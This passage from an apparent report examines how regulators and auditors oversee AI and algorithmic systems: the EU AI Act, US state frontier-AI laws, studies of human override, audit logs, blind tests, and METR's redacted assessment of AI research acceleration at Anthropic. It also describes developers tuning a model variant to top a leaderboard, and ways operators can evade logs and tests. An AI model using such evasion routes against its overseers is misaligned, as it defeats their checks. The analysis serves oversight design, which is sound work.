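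LMArena's reply largely resolves the concern about luck, provided the published score comes from new votes. But trying 27 versions still gives a developer the advantage of learning what the site's voters like, which may differ from what other users need. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version the public could download was different and ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

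## Oversight rules that depend on honest relay, and how to check it

LMArena could test Meta's public model because anyone could download it. Regulators, auditors and courts can seldom test a system so directly. Most oversight rules require the organisation that uses the system to keep records, appoint someone to supervise it and explain its decisions. The overseer therefore learns about the machine's output from the organisation it is supposed to oversee.

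### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists many of these, including software for screening job applicants and some tools for police, courts and immigration authorities. Four articles matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.
- **Article 14** requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.
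- **Article 26** covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must appoint competent overseers, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them.

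Article 14 mentions automation bias by name but has no equivalent warning about overseers who influence the output. The closest provision is in Article 26, which makes deployers responsible for the relevance and representativeness of any input data they control. That might cover a manager who leaves a page out of an application, but it less clearly covers one who asks a leading question.

An authority that asks for the logs in time may find runs that nobody reported. For face recognition searches, Article 12 requires the logs to record at least when each search took place, which database it used and who verified the result. They have to include the input only for searches that led to a match, so an auditor could count a detective's failed searches without being able to see which edited photos the detective had tried.

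Article 26 also requires police to document each such search in the case file and show that record to regulators on request, except for sensitive operational data. Other laws determine what a defendant learns. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the search. This resembles the American rule that a match is only an investigative lead. Police could satisfy the European rule too easily if a witness picks the same lookalike from a line-up.

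The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, but only for decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. A manager who made up her mind before consulting the software could say that the article does not apply, or could exaggerate the software's role to justify the decision. A rejected applicant would have trouble disproving either account.

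Most of these duties are not yet in force. Lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026. Articles 12, 14 and 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October.

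Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

### What American states ask of frontier developers

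Three American states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

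| Law | What the overseer can check directly | What it learns through the regulated party |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Stored logs and police files, if it requests them | How staff chose the inputs, and how much the output mattered |
| California SB 53 | Public models, and reports from whistleblowers or the public | Most incidents, and risks from internal models |
| New York RAISE Act | Public models | Most incidents, and how the developer follows its framework |
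| Illinois SB 315 | Public models and, from 2028, an independent auditor's findings | Incidents, and anything the auditor does not see |

A developer reports an incident only after noticing it and deciding it is critical. If a state receives no reports for a year, it can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer classified every incident as minor. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours doesn't help, but California's whistleblower protection does because it gives the state a source the developer doesn't control.

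SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the original for five years. The public at least knows that something is missing, and an investigator can later ask for the original.

### Green's critique and the Allegheny studies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that having a person oversee a machine achieves much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 oversight policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person can override the output, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

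Green argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. In experiments, they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at judging which is which. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame the front-line worker when it fails. He wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using it.

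His first argument is about people who try to check the machine and fail. The operators in this report pose a different problem, because they have already decided and may not be trying to check it. If a handler cues a dog, it makes little sense to rely on the handler to catch the dog's errors.

The strongest reply to Green comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of later entering foster care. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

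A technical fault gave staff some wrong scores for a time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call and the family's records, and seem to have noticed when a score did not match it.

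Cheng and colleagues then analysed four years of decisions for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have exceeded the share of white children by 20 percentage points. Under staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool handled badly.

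The comparison is with a policy the county never used, since the tool was there to advise staff. A smaller racial gap also doesn't mean that children were better protected, and the study's findings on accuracy were less clear. But the two studies together are good evidence that people can filter out a machine's mistakes in ordinary work. The high-performing 10% of bail judges are further evidence of this.

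Elsewhere, overrides have made things worse, as those by most of the mid-Atlantic judges did. I doubt any general rule for or against overrides would suit both places. Green's proposal can accommodate Allegheny because Green asks for this kind of evidence before an agency relies on human oversight. Researchers could supply the evidence only because the county had stored the scores separately from the decisions.

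### Recording a view before the output appears

An operator can write down her own view, and how sure she is, before the software shows its answer. This record distinguishes automation bias from selective citation. Suppose 100 hiring memos cite the software to support the manager's choice, and in 85 of them the manager had recorded the same choice before seeing the software's answer. The software could have changed at most 15 of those decisions, although it may have made managers more confident in the rest.

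Deciding first may also make people less dependent on the machine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, though participants liked them less.

However, people who record an answer before seeing the AI's output may become committed to that answer, which is a particular problem with operators who tend to defend their first impressions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

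A decision-maker who must record her choice before seeing the software's output can undermine the record by entering something vague, so a form that accepts "leaning towards the first candidate" would be of little use. The software should withhold its output until she has chosen and should not let her edit the entry afterwards, but it can't detect whether she has already looked at the output on another device.

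### Withholding facts the examiner does not need

A record made in advance does not stop an operator's beliefs from influencing the output. Forensic scientists have tried to prevent this by controlling what the examiner knows. In *linear sequential unmasking*, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, the examiner works in a fixed order:

1. She examines the trace from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, and records what she sees.
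2. Only then does she receive the suspect's print for comparison.
3. She may revise her first analysis, within limits, but has to record each change.
4. She never learns facts that are irrelevant to the comparison, such as whether the suspect confessed.

Dror, Charlton and Péron had shown in 2006 why this might be necessary. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier, but said the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Three experts said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original conclusion. The prints were the same, so the changes came from the story or from the experts' ordinary inconsistency. Five experts are too few to establish how often the effect occurs.

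Dror and Hampikian (2011) later gave 17 analysts the DNA results from a real rape case, without the background. The original analysts had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect. One of the 17 agreed, four called the data inconclusive and 12 excluded the suspect. The study covers only one case. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, so background knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

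These experiments show that context can change an expert's judgment, but they provide less evidence about how much sequential unmasking improves results once a laboratory adopts it.

The method suits operators with narrow tasks. A dog handler doesn't need to know why police suspect a driver, and a face recognition analyst doesn't need the candidates' criminal records. It would have been a bad rule for Allegheny's call staff, who used case details to catch wrong scores. One solution is to have one person run the machine without the background and give the decision to someone else who has all of it.

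That division fails if the second person tips off the first. It can also fail without anyone speaking, because a handler who sees four officers around a car with its doors open can guess what they expect.

### Keeping every query and output

An overseer with the full set of results can see which ones were left out or misrepresented. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies must register trials with the agency if they want to use them in support of a drug. The agency considered 38 of the 74 registered trials positive, or 51%. Of the published trials, 94% appeared positive. Companies or researchers had left 22 unfavourable trials unpublished and presented another 11 as positive.

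Each published paper could look convincing by itself. The omissions became visible only because the agency had a list of the trials before anyone knew the results. A log of an operator's queries can expose selective reporting in the same way, so long as the system creates each entry automatically.

A log need not take away the operator's freedom to decide. Suppose the sales manager's company keeps one for her choice between two finalists:

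| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9:02 | Manager prefers the first candidate, who calmed a difficult client during the trial week |
| 9:10 | Neutral question: software picks the second candidate |
| 9:12 | Same question with the applications in reverse order: software picks the second |
| 9:25 | Manager adds her notes about the client: software picks the first |
| 9:40 | Manager chooses the first candidate |

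She could truthfully tell the director that the software had picked her candidate, but the log shows the director that it did so only after receiving her notes. Its last answer therefore repeats her evidence and should not count as a second opinion. She may still be right, since the applications contained no information about the client, and the log does not prevent her from hiring the person she wants.

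The log can also help her over time. Across her twenty hires, it would show the eight where the chatbot disagreed with her and her memo omitted the disagreement. If most of those eight people did well, she would have some evidence that her judgment adds something, though eight is a small number and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

A user can evade the log by trying out wordings on a chatbot on her own phone and using the company's system only once she knows which one works. A log can also be incomplete by design. California's SB 524, for example, makes police keep the first AI draft of a report but not every later one. A reader with thousands of entries may never open them, so the first page should show the number of runs and the number of different answers.

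### Sending the output past the operator

The overseer can also get the output directly from the machine. In the Midwestern court that Esthappan observed, pretrial officers presented the risk scores at the hearing, so the judge did not control the relay. Direct delivery prevents an operator from misreporting or omitting the output, but it does not prevent cueing or stop an agency from altering the tool. Even if ICE had sent its tool's output straight to every detainee after June 2017, none would have received a recommendation for release.

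A recent case at the AI company Anthropic shows how much outside investigators can examine directly and where they still depend on relayed information. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks there in the autumn of 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided its models for free.

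METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

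METR's access revealed something the public could not have seen. In August, Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

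The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the line, and readers could reasonably have imagined it was 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had found the conclusion of Anthropic's February report inadequately supported, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk.

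METR took the operator's role when it published its findings, with the public as the reader. As partial protection against a misleading relay, it had negotiated the right to share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and state whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

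Readers can't infer whether the missing evidence suggested fast or slow progress. In Milgrom's argument, silence counts against a seller because a seller would show anything favourable. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to hide details of its methods either way.

The public evidence supports a wide range of estimates. According to Bot Mutiny, the main benchmark showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

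Anthropic also had some control over what METR examined. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

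A second reader could check METR's judgment without making the secrets public. In November, a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic could keep the document from competitors without withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

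### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

Kentucky's rule required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. A rule like this makes agreement easier and leaves it unexplained. If judges had to explain their decision either way, agreeing would no longer take less effort, and a reader could compare their reasons for following the tool with their reasons for departing from it. It would also be harder for judges to cite the tool selectively, because they would have to mention its output in every decision.

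The timing of a request for an explanation probably matters more than the explanation's length. Lerner and Tetlock's review of the psychological research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think more critically when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend the choice they have made, and a box labelled "reasons" at the end of a form encourages them to do so.

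In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other aspects of the task.

Stock phrases are the obvious way to defeat the requirement, as the standard opening statement in Esthappan's court suggests. A language model can now write a specific, plausible reason for either choice in seconds. It might be better to ask decision-makers what fact would have changed their decision, since an auditor can then look for cases where that fact was present and the decision stayed the same. I know of no test of this in a court or agency.

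### Blank and decoy tests

Testing whether an operator's expectations affect the output requires cases in which those expectations are wrong. Lit told dog handlers that red paper marked hidden scents when there were none. An employer could slip two applications, identical except for the name, into a manager's pile and check whether the software's answer changes with her preference.

Such tests work best when the operator can't recognise them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, mixes mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Hundl and colleagues (2020) report that examiners had completed 901 of these samples and recognised only 51 as tests. This suggests that an organisation can run blind tests routinely, although a laboratory can imitate a package of evidence more easily than a police force can stage a traffic stop.

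A few tests can't rule out a high rate of false alerts. A dog that gives no false alerts in 30 searches of empty cars could still have a false alert rate of almost 10%, because a dog with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 30. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 searches in a row without a false alert. Those searches would also need to include whatever makes the handler suspicious in the field, since a dog may make no mistakes when its handler has no opinion about the car but alert falsely when the handler is suspicious.

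An organisation can defeat a blank test by warning staff that it is testing that week, or by choosing blanks so obvious that nobody expects a find. Blank tests also can't detect selective citation, because the operator in a test has no decision to defend.

### Publishing alert rates and citation patterns

Some distortions appear only in totals, such as Lex's 93% alert rate or a judge's habit of citing scores mainly when she agrees with them. Publishing these totals takes little work once the logs exist.

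Publishing such figures does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In 2006, the state ombudsman in New South Wales, Australia, reported that police had found drugs on only about 26% of the more than 10,000 people their dogs had singled out. Police continued to use the dogs in much the same way. Chicago's mayor did end the ShotSpotter contract three years after the inspector general published the 9.1% figure, but campaigners had also been pressing for that.

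Operators can also improve a published rate without improving the evidence. Suppose a dog alerts on 90 of every 100 cars that officers already suspect. An alert can multiply the chance of a find by at most 1.11. If the handler also walks the dog past 200 parked cars that nobody suspects, and the dog ignores them all, the overall alert rate falls to 30% and the apparent limit rises to 3.33, but the limit for a suspected driver is still 1.11. A police force should therefore publish separate rates for cars that officers already suspected and cars they chose at random.
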